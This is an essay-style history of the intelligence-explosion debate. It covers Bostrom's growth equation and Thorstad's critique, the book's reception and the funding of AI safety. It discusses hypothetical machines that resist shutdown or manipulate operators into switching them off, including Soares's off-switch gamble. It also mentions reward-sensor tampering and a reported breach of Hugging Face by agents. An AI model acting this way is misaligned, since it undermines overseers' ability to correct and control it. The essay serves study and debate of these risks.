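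An opponent can reply that this definition leaves out the abilities that might lead a machine to good goals. Thorstad (2024) suggests in a footnote to *Against the singularity hypothesis* that greater general intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, which would challenge Bostrom's thesis if the machine were also motivated to act morally. By adding that condition, Thorstad concedes the point Bostrom had made to Yudkowsky in 1998, that understanding morality is different from following it. A more important limit of the thesis is that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely developers are to build a dangerous one.

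The argument for instrumental convergence assumes that a machine will try to get as much as possible of whatever it values. Burden et al. point out that people do not obviously behave like this, so human-level intelligence does not require it. They leave open whether superintelligence does. A machine that stops when a result is good enough has much less reason to gather unlimited resources.

Limiting the goal is not enough if the machine still maximises. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop can never be completely certain of its count. If checking again raises its confidence from 99.99% to 99.999%, it will check again, and it could end up turning the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

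An off switch presents a similar difficulty, according to Soares and colleagues, whose work Burden et al. describe. Suppose a machine expects its project to be worth 5 points. It will resist being switched off if shutdown is worth 3 points, and will try to make people press the switch if shutdown is worth 8. Even if shutdown is worth exactly 5, the machine can take a gamble that yields 10 points or nothing with equal probability. If the gamble fails, it provokes its operators into switching it off and collects 5 points anyway. This raises its average to 7.5, which gives it a reason to take large risks.

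Omohundro's drives could also slow an intelligence explosion. An AI driven to preserve its goals has reason not to build a smarter successor until it knows how to give the successor the same goals. If this is hard for machines too, the drive to preserve goals could outweigh the drive to improve, at least for a while.

### Bostrom's growth equation

Bostrom returned to the question of speed in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he proposed the equation

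rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If researchers supply ten units of effort a year and each unit of improvement takes five, intelligence rises by two units a year. This follows from the definitions, but a forecast also needs assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance change as the machine becomes more intelligent.

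Let *I* be the machine's intelligence, with a starting value of 1, and suppose the machine does all the research itself, so that effort is proportional to *I*. If resistance stays constant, then

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, which gives *I* = e^(*t*/*k*).

This is exponential growth, and the constant *k* sets its pace. If resistance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, because a cleverer machine finds each further unit easier, the equation becomes

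d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/*k*, which gives *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/*k*).

As *t* approaches *k*, the denominator approaches zero and intelligence becomes infinite. If resistance rises in proportion to *I*, it cancels the growing effort and intelligence grows at a constant rate. If resistance rises with the square of *I*, growth keeps slowing. The table shows all four cases, starting at the same pace, with *k* set at two years.

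| How resistance changes | Equation | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/*k* | 1 year | 1.8 years | 1.998 years |
| Stays constant | d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k* | 1.4 years | 4.6 years | 13.8 years |
| Rises as *I* | d*I*/d*t* = 1/*k* | 2 years | 18 years | 1,998 years |
| Rises as *I*² | d*I*/d*t* = 1/(*kI*) | 3 years | 99 years | about 1 million years |

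The doubling times range only from one year to three, so it would be hard to tell from early progress which case applied. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses the word "singularity" only for growth that becomes infinite at a definite date. No real machine could grow that way, but even the constant case would produce a startling thousandfold increase in under fourteen years.

Bostrom's own example uses falling resistance. Thorstad reports that the machine's intelligence in this example doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures follow if human researchers alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, and the machine adds effort that starts equal to theirs and grows in proportion to its intelligence. The time to reach *I* times the starting intelligence is 18 × log₂(2*I*/(1 + *I*)) months,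 which gives 7.5 months when *I* is 2 and approaches 18 as *I* grows without limit.

An explosion remains possible even if resistance rises, because effort may rise faster. Suppose effort grows as *I*ᵃ and resistance as *I*ᵇ, where *I* is the AI's intelligence. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to *I*ᵃ⁻ᵇ and becomes infinite in finite time if *a* − *b* is greater than 1. An AI that is twice as capable might supply more than twice the effort if its owners could also run it faster and make more copies.

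### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, published the most detailed philosophical criticism of these growth assumptions. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that rapid growth would then continue through several orders of magnitude, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence. He cites a 1960 model that extrapolated past growth to predict that the world's population, now about eight billion, would become infinite in 2026.

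Thorstad's best evidence shows that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so machines would face it too, though they may be better than people at absorbing what is already known.

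He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only nine hours of a ten-hour process, it will still take at least one hour, so it can never run more than ten times as fast. Designing software may become very quick while mining, building factories and generating electricity remain slow. Chip makers have also come close to physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. These points count strongly against a takeoff lasting days, but they are less reassuring about a slower one, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year.

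Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Leading chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear increases in players' ratings. But those ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. It is unclear whether intelligence corresponds to the rating or to the odds.

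Thorstad then examines the arguments for rapid growth. He objects that Chalmers supports a claim about many generations of machines with one example, Turing, from the early days of computing, when there were many easy discoveries to make. He adds that the example shows little about intelligence, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but worse at designing computers. Both criticisms are fair, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no direct support.

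The research effort behind each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that resistance to improvement was rising. Bostrom had assumed that computing improved at a steady exponential rate with roughly constant effort, which would mean that resistance was falling.

This conclusion depends on whether progress is counted in doublings or in transistors. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of about three million over that period, so each later doubling added far more transistors. The effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000, and Bostrom's equation uses effort per unit. If a transistor is the unit of ability, resistance fell nearly as fast as he assumed, and the ability of an AI whose research effort grew in line with the number of transistors would still reach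 infinity in finite time. Correcting Bostrom's history is therefore not enough to refute his model, and Thorstad makes a stronger objection, that transistors are a poor measure of intelligence.

### Replies to Thorstad

Tom Davidson, of the nonprofit Forethought, and a philosopher co-author responded with a paper, introduced in the forum post *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also model the conditions for strong growth mathematically. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety within a short time.

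Readers of the forum post disagreed about whether copies of an AI would add as much research as the same number of people, as the paper assumes. In one example, a company can either duplicate a talented researcher called Ava or hire more people. The author who replied argued that Ava's copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while each additional recruit would on average be less talented than the last. The critic thought that a few copies would help but that a company full of Avas would share the same blind spots. They were arguing about how quickly effort grows, which is the exponent *a* in Bostrom's equation.

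Thorstad accepts that people can argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion, but thinks this makes their task harder. They must explain how machines that improve slowly would overpower everyone else, how machines with ordinary abilities would cause a catastrophe, and why people should act now rather than leave the problem to a better-informed generation. Others reply that critics often mistake separate routes to disaster for a single chain of events, and that closing one of several routes does not remove the danger. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) summarises this dispute.

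### What definitions can settle and what needs measurement

Philosophers can settle some of these questions by making the terms precise. Whether cleverer machines are necessarily better designers depends on what "cleverer" means, and Chalmers's version avoids the problem by naming a specific skill. Whether intelligence and goals can vary independently in principle is also a conceptual question. The choice of a scale is conceptual too, and it must be made before anyone can ask whether resistance is rising or falling.

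Researchers need experiments, not definitions, to learn how quickly AI becomes harder to improve once they have made the easy discoveries, how much research a thousand copies of one system can do, whether skill at programming brings skill at science, and which goals a given training method produces.

The kind of improvement researchers measure also matters. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It became far stronger, but only within a learning method that people had designed. The paper contrasts such improvements with a process that sustains itself without human help, which nobody has come close to demonstrating. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from one impressive gain. They would have to follow several generations of AI systems and record how much of the research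 each one did and how much that research improved the next. AI companies began publishing such figures only in the 2020s.

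## Bostrom's Superintelligence and its first readers, 2014–2016

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, the book in which Bostrom published his growth equation, began as a survey of existential risks. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that around 2009 he had sketched chapters on bioengineering, nanotechnology and other dangers. Many of these came to seem less compelling to him, and he eventually moved the growing chapter on AI into a new file. Oxford University Press published the book in July 2014.

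### The argument of the book

Bostrom starts from surveys of researchers, which suggested to him a sizeable chance of human-level AI by the middle of the century. Machines could pass that level because people can copy them, edit them and give them more memory. Progress beyond it might be fast, since the brains of a "village idiot" and a genius are almost identical, and a method that produces one may soon produce the other. The first project to reach superintelligence could then be so far ahead that its machine could impose its goals on the whole world. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so the default outcome is probably a catastrophe. Simple precautions tend to fail. In an example from Bostrom's colleague Armstrong, a machine told to keep people safe and happy might entomb them in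 concrete with a heroin drip. Designers therefore need to solve this "control problem" before anyone builds a superintelligence, and solving it may take longer than building the machine.

Bostrom hedged nearly every step of his argument. He warned readers that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote, "I don't know which ones." This uncertainty is consistent with his practical conclusion, because even a modest chance that the whole argument is right gives people reason to start research. It is less consistent with calling catastrophe the default. For example, if five independent steps each had a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be only 17%. That calculation is a rough guide at best, since the steps are not independent and a slow takeoff could also end badly.

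Little in the book was new. The intelligence explosion came from Good, the comparison of the village idiot with Einstein came from Yudkowsky, and Bostrom had published his two theses about goals in 2012. Brundage (2015) valued the book as a synthesis in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal Futures. He found it more rigorous and comprehensive than any of the earlier work, which had consisted mostly of conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject and that academics stayed away for fear of resembling them. His book made that fear easier to overcome because it was cautious and came from a university press.

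### How the book spread

On 1 May 2014, before the book came out, the Independent published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Prompted by the film *Transcendence*, they warned that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 2 August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". A day later he wrote that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader", or start-up program, for digital superintelligence. The Economist covered the book that month, and Bostrom spoke at DeepMind in September. The book became a New York Times bestseller. The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought it important. Bill Gates also recommended it, and in China in March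 2015 he asked how anyone could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is".

Many people met the argument through a blog. On 22 January 2015 Tim Urban, who writes Wait But Why, published the first of two long illustrated essays. In *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), he told readers that he had spent three weeks on it because AI was "by far THE most important topic for our future". Muehlhauser, who had been running MIRI, thought the essays were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's bestseller a decade earlier. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), he agreed with them in general but wanted to correct many details.

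Urban combined two ideas that their authors had kept apart. His first essay follows Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, under which technological progress speeds up smoothly over centuries. The second, from 27 January, opens with a quotation from Bostrom and describes a sudden explosion. Urban drew intelligence as a staircase with chimpanzees one step below people. He wrote that a machine might take years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to the human one, but only hours per step once it was two steps above people, and that it might later climb four steps every second. He gave no calculation for these speeds. Hanson had been asking Yudkowsky to justify figures of this kind since 1998, but the essay does not mention that anyone disputed them.

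Bostrom gave a TED talk in March 2015 and a BBC interview in September. In October he and Tegmark briefed diplomats at the United Nations in New York. The New Yorker published its profile of Bostrom in November.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, in 2014. From 2 to 5 January 2015 the institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and people from the AI safety community to San Juan. According to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), it shared the costs with the Cambridge centre for existential risk and with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee, as did Russell and his textbook co-author Norvig, who was Google's director of research. A researcher from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute helped to organise the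 meeting and write its technical agenda (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015).

Only one of the five main sessions was about the intelligence explosion. The speakers at that session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", were Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Vinge and Yudkowsky joined the panel afterwards. Hanson took part in the session on economics, and Sandberg also attended, so five people from the 1998 debate were now meeting the heads of leading laboratories. Another participant, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI at the end of the year. The organisers barred journalists and let nobody share a talk without the speaker's permission, so there is little record of who persuaded whom. One LessWrong member, in *Slides online from The Future of AI*, welcomed the meeting as a sign of "AI risk concerns going mainstream".

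Selman had seen a very different reaction in 2009, when he and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft helped to run a meeting at Asilomar in California for the main association of AI researchers. Selman recalled the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Most participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and the panel on long-term risks suspected that transhumanists had created "a perception of urgency".

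Khatchadourian links the change of mood to dramatic improvements between the two meetings in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on huge amounts of data. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that computers would not be able to describe a picture for at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network did not understand what it saw, but he came to Puerto Rico. Surprises like this would have made researchers more receptive even without Bostrom's book.

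The conference produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The letter referred to avoiding "pitfalls" and building systems that do what people want. It did not mention superintelligence, so a researcher who cared only about reliable driverless cars could sign it. The signatures show that safety had become a respectable topic, but not how many signatories accepted Bostrom's argument.

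### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reproduces his statement, which begins "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk had been warning the public about AI since the previous summer, so the letter can explain at most the timing of his gift.

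Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants. In July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million, as Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million. Open Philanthropy thought too many good proposals would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000.

The grants covered much more than superintelligence:

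- Three teams worked on AI that learns what people want by watching their behaviour.
- Benja Fallenstein of MIRI studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human interests.
- Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI that explains its decisions.
- Tom Dietterich, president of the AI researchers' association, studied how a learning system can notice that it has met something its designers never anticipated.
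- Other researchers examined the economic effects of AI and human control over weapons.

The only grant for a research centre, about $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge project. The Future of Life Institute held back Musk's remaining $4 million. Conn (2018) reports in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that $2 million of Musk's money later paid for ten more grants, this time for work on AI with general human-level abilities.

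Bostrom's staff helped to evaluate proposals in the competition that funded his centre. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute was heavily involved in running the competition, and five applicants worked or had worked there. Open Philanthropy, whose own staff had friends among the applicants, was satisfied that the panel had judged proposals on quality. It also noticed that deep learning, the method behind the recent breakthroughs, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Some strong applicants had withdrawn, perhaps because the grants were too small to justify the work of applying. After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy (2017) found it difficult to assess the programme's effect on the field.

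### What Oxford claimed

For the British government's 2021 assessment of university research, Oxford submitted a case study under philosophy, *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*. It credits Bostrom's book and his colleagues' work with changing public opinion, government policy, company practice and philanthropy. The government uses these periodic assessments to distribute funding, and universities must show, among other things, that their research has affected the outside world. The case study covers the years up to 2020, when the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring.

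Oxford reported sales of more than 250,000 copies and translations into 31 languages, which is strong evidence that the book was popular. It also claimed that *Superintelligence* had reached over seven million people. That figure matches the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk, 4.8 million on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube. Some of those views may have come from the same people, and someone who watched part of the talk did not necessarily read the book. As evidence that the book had changed minds, Oxford collected social media posts by readers who said it had persuaded them. These readers may well have been sincere, but their posts can't show how typical they were.

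The evidence of influence on policy is weaker. Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee in October 2017, and the committee later recommended more funding for doctoral students in AI. Oxford presents the recommendation as a result of his testimony, but universities often ask for such funding, and it has little to do with superintelligence. Better evidence comes from a parliamentary group that quoted Dafoe on international cooperation just before recommending it, though members may have quoted him because they already agreed.

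Oxford also took credit for a 2020 OpenAI-led report on trustworthy AI, saying that researchers at Bostrom's institute "led by Miles Brundage" had contributed to it. Brundage, who reviewed *Superintelligence*, joined the institute in 2016. According to Oxford's own staff list, he left in August 2018, and he was working at OpenAI when the report appeared.

Oxford's best evidence concerns Open Philanthropy, which had committed about $115 million since 2015 to work on risks from advanced AI. In 2016, well before Oxford needed testimonials, Open Philanthropy's chief executive publicly named *Superintelligence* as one reason he came to take these risks seriously, and he was describing his own decision. A programme officer's email praising the institute's influence is less independent, because it dates from October 2020 and came from the institute's largest donor.

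*Superintelligence* probably helped to move money and attention sooner, but the evidence from Oxford cannot separate its effect from that of two other causes. Hawking and his co-authors had published their warning two months before the book appeared, and progress in deep learning was changing researchers' minds at the same time.

### The first critics

Brundage concluded that Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore the risks of future AI. He was less sure that the problem was "the essential task of our age", as Bostrom called it, and he thought the book left the intelligence explosion unsettled. He cited three doubters:

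- **Robin Hanson**, as in his debates with Yudkowsky, saw no single place where one project could improve intelligence and race ahead.
- **Katja Grace** found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance much faster, which matters if a machine's own research effort is supposed to drive the explosion.
- **Yoshua Bengio**, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that both machines and people might run into a "wall" as problems become exponentially more complex. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

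Brundage also thought the final chapters gave too little practical advice. Bostrom wanted society to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones, but he barely discussed which technologies these were or how anyone could control their pace.

Other AI researchers thought the subject premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford said AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the worry a "Frankenstein complex" and told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. But he accepted that the field would have to face Bostrom's questions one day.

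In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) listed answers to such critics and labelled the mistake he saw in each. He thought Ng and Etzioni had both misunderstood Bostrom's argument about timing, which was that preparing for superintelligence might take decades, not that it would arrive soon. He also accused Ng of assuming that a dangerous machine must be malevolent, and thought Etzioni had overlooked that machines with almost any goal would seek some of the same means to achieve it.

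Russell answered with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's confidence doesn't guarantee safety, but not that a breakthrough in AI is near, and earlier predictions about AI have failed. Still, the sceptics' timetable now looks less plausible, because within ten years of Etzioni's remark hundreds of millions of people were using AI systems that could hold conversations and write programs.

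A researcher could doubt that AI would arrive soon and still think it would be hard to control. Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, told Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in 2015 that he expected AI no sooner than 2070. He also said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

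### Cegłowski on why clever people believe it

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski was more interested in the people who believed Bostrom's argument. In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Cegłowski 2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, he first reduced Bostrom's case to six premises: thinking minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, much better minds are possible, computers can still become far faster, an AI would learn and redesign itself at a computer's pace, and it would want to improve itself. He accepted the first four and attacked the last two, along with the idea that intelligence is a single quantity.

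Cegłowski argued that Stephen Hawking, however brilliant, could not talk a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill emus in the 1930s and failed. These examples show that the more intelligent side does not always get its way, but people still largely decide what happens to cats and emus. His stronger point was that children need years of contact with the world, so an AI that had to learn from people might also develop at a human pace. He also observed that AI was improving because engineers fed more data to fairly simple networks, which had no obvious part for a machine to keep rewriting. This counts against an AI that edits its own code, but less against one that does the research needed to train its successor.

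Cegłowski then asked whether something about very clever people makes them vulnerable to the idea. He said he was easily persuaded himself. As a young man in Vermont, he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He borrowed a remedy from the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who had found himself believing every crank history he read and then every rebuttal. Since they could not all be true, Alexander decided to distrust his own feeling of being convinced. Cegłowski compared the case for AI risk to one made by visitors in strange robes, whose argument that a UFO is coming cannot be answered. A listener could take the "inside view" and examine their arguments, or take the "outside view" and consider how strangely they are dressed.

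Cegłowski suggested several reasons why the idea appeals. In his view, people who are good at abstract reasoning trust long chains of it, even when they cannot test the result. Multiplying tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives makes a programmer's work seem more important than fighting malaria or war. The idea also offers atheists immortality and a god they can build themselves, and enthusiasts admire one another for following it to outlandish conclusions. He thought it affected how powerful people behaved, and he accused believers in Silicon Valley, with Sam Altman as his main example, of working through Bostrom's list of six skills a machine would need to take over the world.

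Cegłowski supported these explanations with anecdotes, and did not check whether clever people are more likely to believe in the danger. Even if he was right about their motives, people can believe something true for bad reasons. The outside view is a good reason to demand more evidence from anyone who predicts the end of the world, but it cannot show whether the prediction is correct. By that reasoning, Rutherford should have ignored Szilard. The talk has still lasted, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was recommending it ten years later.

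Matthew Graves answered Cegłowski's talk point by point in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He took Cegłowski's main concern to be that fear of a distant danger would distract people from how others could misuse AI now. Cegłowski had ended the talk by calling surveillance a powerful system of social control in the hands of people "distracted by a crazy idea". Bostrom had the opposite worry. When Khatchadourian asked him about researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, he said he feared it would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

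## How donors came to fund work on superintelligence, 2011–2026

Before 2015, work on the long-term concerns that Bostrom wanted to protect depended on small donations and an occasional rich backer, such as Thiel in California or Martin in Oxford. In 2015, Musk's grants brought in more money. For most of the following decade, the largest donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through the foundation Good Ventures, largely on the advice of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had earlier declined for years to recommend Yudkowsky's institute. He published his reasons for refusing and, later, for changing his mind, so his change of view is unusually well documented.

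### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence that they help people cheaply. Around that time Karnofsky met Carl Shulman and others, who told him about *Astronomical Waste* and the Singularity Institute. In June 2010 GiveWell's blog published his view that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off (GiveWell 2010). But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

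Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder, tried to persuade Karnofsky the next year in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published online. Tallinn wanted research on tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave abnormally. He admitted that the value of such tools was hard to judge when nobody knew how soon they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

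Karnofsky set out his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong. He began by imagining that the institute had built a superintelligence, written a proof that it was Friendly, and had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the machine on. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and that cryptographers often find that a "provably secure" system is insecure because the proof used the wrong definition of security.

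Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, and nothing in its design would lead it to trick the driver into taking that route. Tools and agents both calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, but a tool then shows people the result, while an agent carries the action out. He believed that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that a very intelligent tool could help them solve the safety problem.

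Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy would be security measures. His critics forecast this better than he did, since AI companies now deploy agents. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI had to bring in outside analysts after its agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

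Karnofsky's remaining technical objection was that the institute's scenario required a sudden jump to general AI. If specialised tools improved first, he argued, they would change the world so much that earlier theories of Friendliness would be useless. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

He also had doubts about the organisation. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. He wrote that enjoyable essays about rationality do not prove the writer is rational, just as good essays on basketball do not prove the writer can play. He suspected that the institute blamed its lack of support on other people's poor reasoning when it should have re-examined its own arguments. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had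 not clearly answered.

Karnofsky suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money into a fund for that cause and wait for a better organisation.

### Why he changed his mind

In 2016 Karnofsky explained his reversal in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The most important change was to his 2012 assumption that every important subject has experts, and that their silence about the institute's arguments meant they knew of strong objections. He had guessed that their objection was his own distinction between tools and agents.

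In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that their colleagues had no particular reasons to dismiss the subject, but mostly weren't interested or avoided it for fear of looking unserious. When he skimmed *Superintelligence* before its publication, he found it clearer than the institute's writing but similar in content, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use the distinction between tools and agents. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that the strong objections he had imagined did not exist.

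This removed a reason for doubt, but it was not evidence that the danger was real. If few researchers had thought about superintelligence, their failure to refute Bostrom was as uninformative as their earlier silence. Karnofsky partly recognised this, concluding that nobody clearly counted as an expert and that nobody he knew of had thought more about the subject than Bostrom and the staff of Yudkowsky's institute.

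Karnofsky's technical reason was better. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and this method may make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning also produces networks whose workings are hard to inspect, whereas he had expected programmers to be able to see how a tool reached its answer. Both developments weakened his 2012 case, regardless of Bostrom's reputation.

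Particular people also influenced Karnofsky. He was impressed by Shulman's wide knowledge and critical reading, and he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a former member of Bostrom's institute who had joined Open Philanthropy. He thought his changing social circle had a relatively minor effect on his views. He also came to trust effective altruists more because they had noticed AI risk early, and this trust led him to give more weight to their arguments about it. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had partly caused one another, and he did not consider readers unreasonable for still holding his old views.

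### How a small chance can outrank a proven charity

Open Philanthropy chooses causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much additional work would help). In May 2016, Karnofsky applied these criteria to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within twenty years. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he had defined this as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately made the term broader than superintelligence, so a donor could accept his case without believing in an intelligence explosion.

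An invented example shows how the test can favour such a cause. Suppose a charity that gives out mosquito nets saves one life for every $5,000, so that $10 million saves 2,000 people. Suppose also that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in the next twenty years and, if it does, a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is

0.10 × 0.05 × 8 billion = 40 million.

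If $10 million of research removes a thousandth of that risk, it saves 40,000 people in expectation, twenty times as many as the nets, without counting later generations. Neglectedness matters because an extra $10 million doubles a field's budget if it was $10 million but adds only 1% if it was $1 billion.

The result depends heavily on the thousandth, which no experiment can measure. If it were one part in 20,000 instead, the two gifts would save the same number of people, and at one part in 100,000 the research would save only 400. Karnofsky had always rejected the argument that "even an infinitesimal chance" justifies a donation, and he was reassured that leading believers gave the main scenarios a probability of 1% or 10%. But the chance that a particular grant prevents a catastrophe is much smaller than the chance that the danger is real, and in the example it is one in 200,000.

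A donor should also trust an estimate based on guesses less than one based on trials, as Karnofsky had argued in 2011. Suppose research grants typically do as much good as the nets, and the errors in estimates based on guesses have nine times the variance of the real differences between grants. If both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the donor should move only a tenth of the way on that scale from the typical value towards the estimate. This reduces the twentyfold advantage to a factor of 20^0.1, or about 1.35.

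Grants can also do harm. Research that made the risk a thousandth larger would, by the same arithmetic, cause 40,000 expected deaths. Karnofsky worried that publicity about AI risk would lead to exaggerated news stories and bad regulation. He thought work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile, but he also thought philanthropists were well placed to take such chances. He pointed to problems researchers could already study, such as a system that learns to tamper with the sensor that reports its reward instead of doing its task.

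To test his thinking, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its usual circle to talk, and spoke with 25. Its staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Some prominent researchers who they thought might be highly sceptical declined, so the sample probably understates the opposition.

### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy began giving on a large scale in 2016. That year, donors gave over $100 million on its recommendation across all its causes, not counting gifts to GiveWell's top charities (Open Philanthropy 2017). In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

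Tallinn became the other main donor. Since 2019 he has given much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where several evaluators judge how useful more money would be to each applicant and the donors decide how much weight to give each evaluator. He reported $44 million in grants for 2023 and $51 million for 2024, though not all of it went to work on AI. For comparison, Stephen McAleese estimated in an overview of the field's funding on LessWrong that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023.

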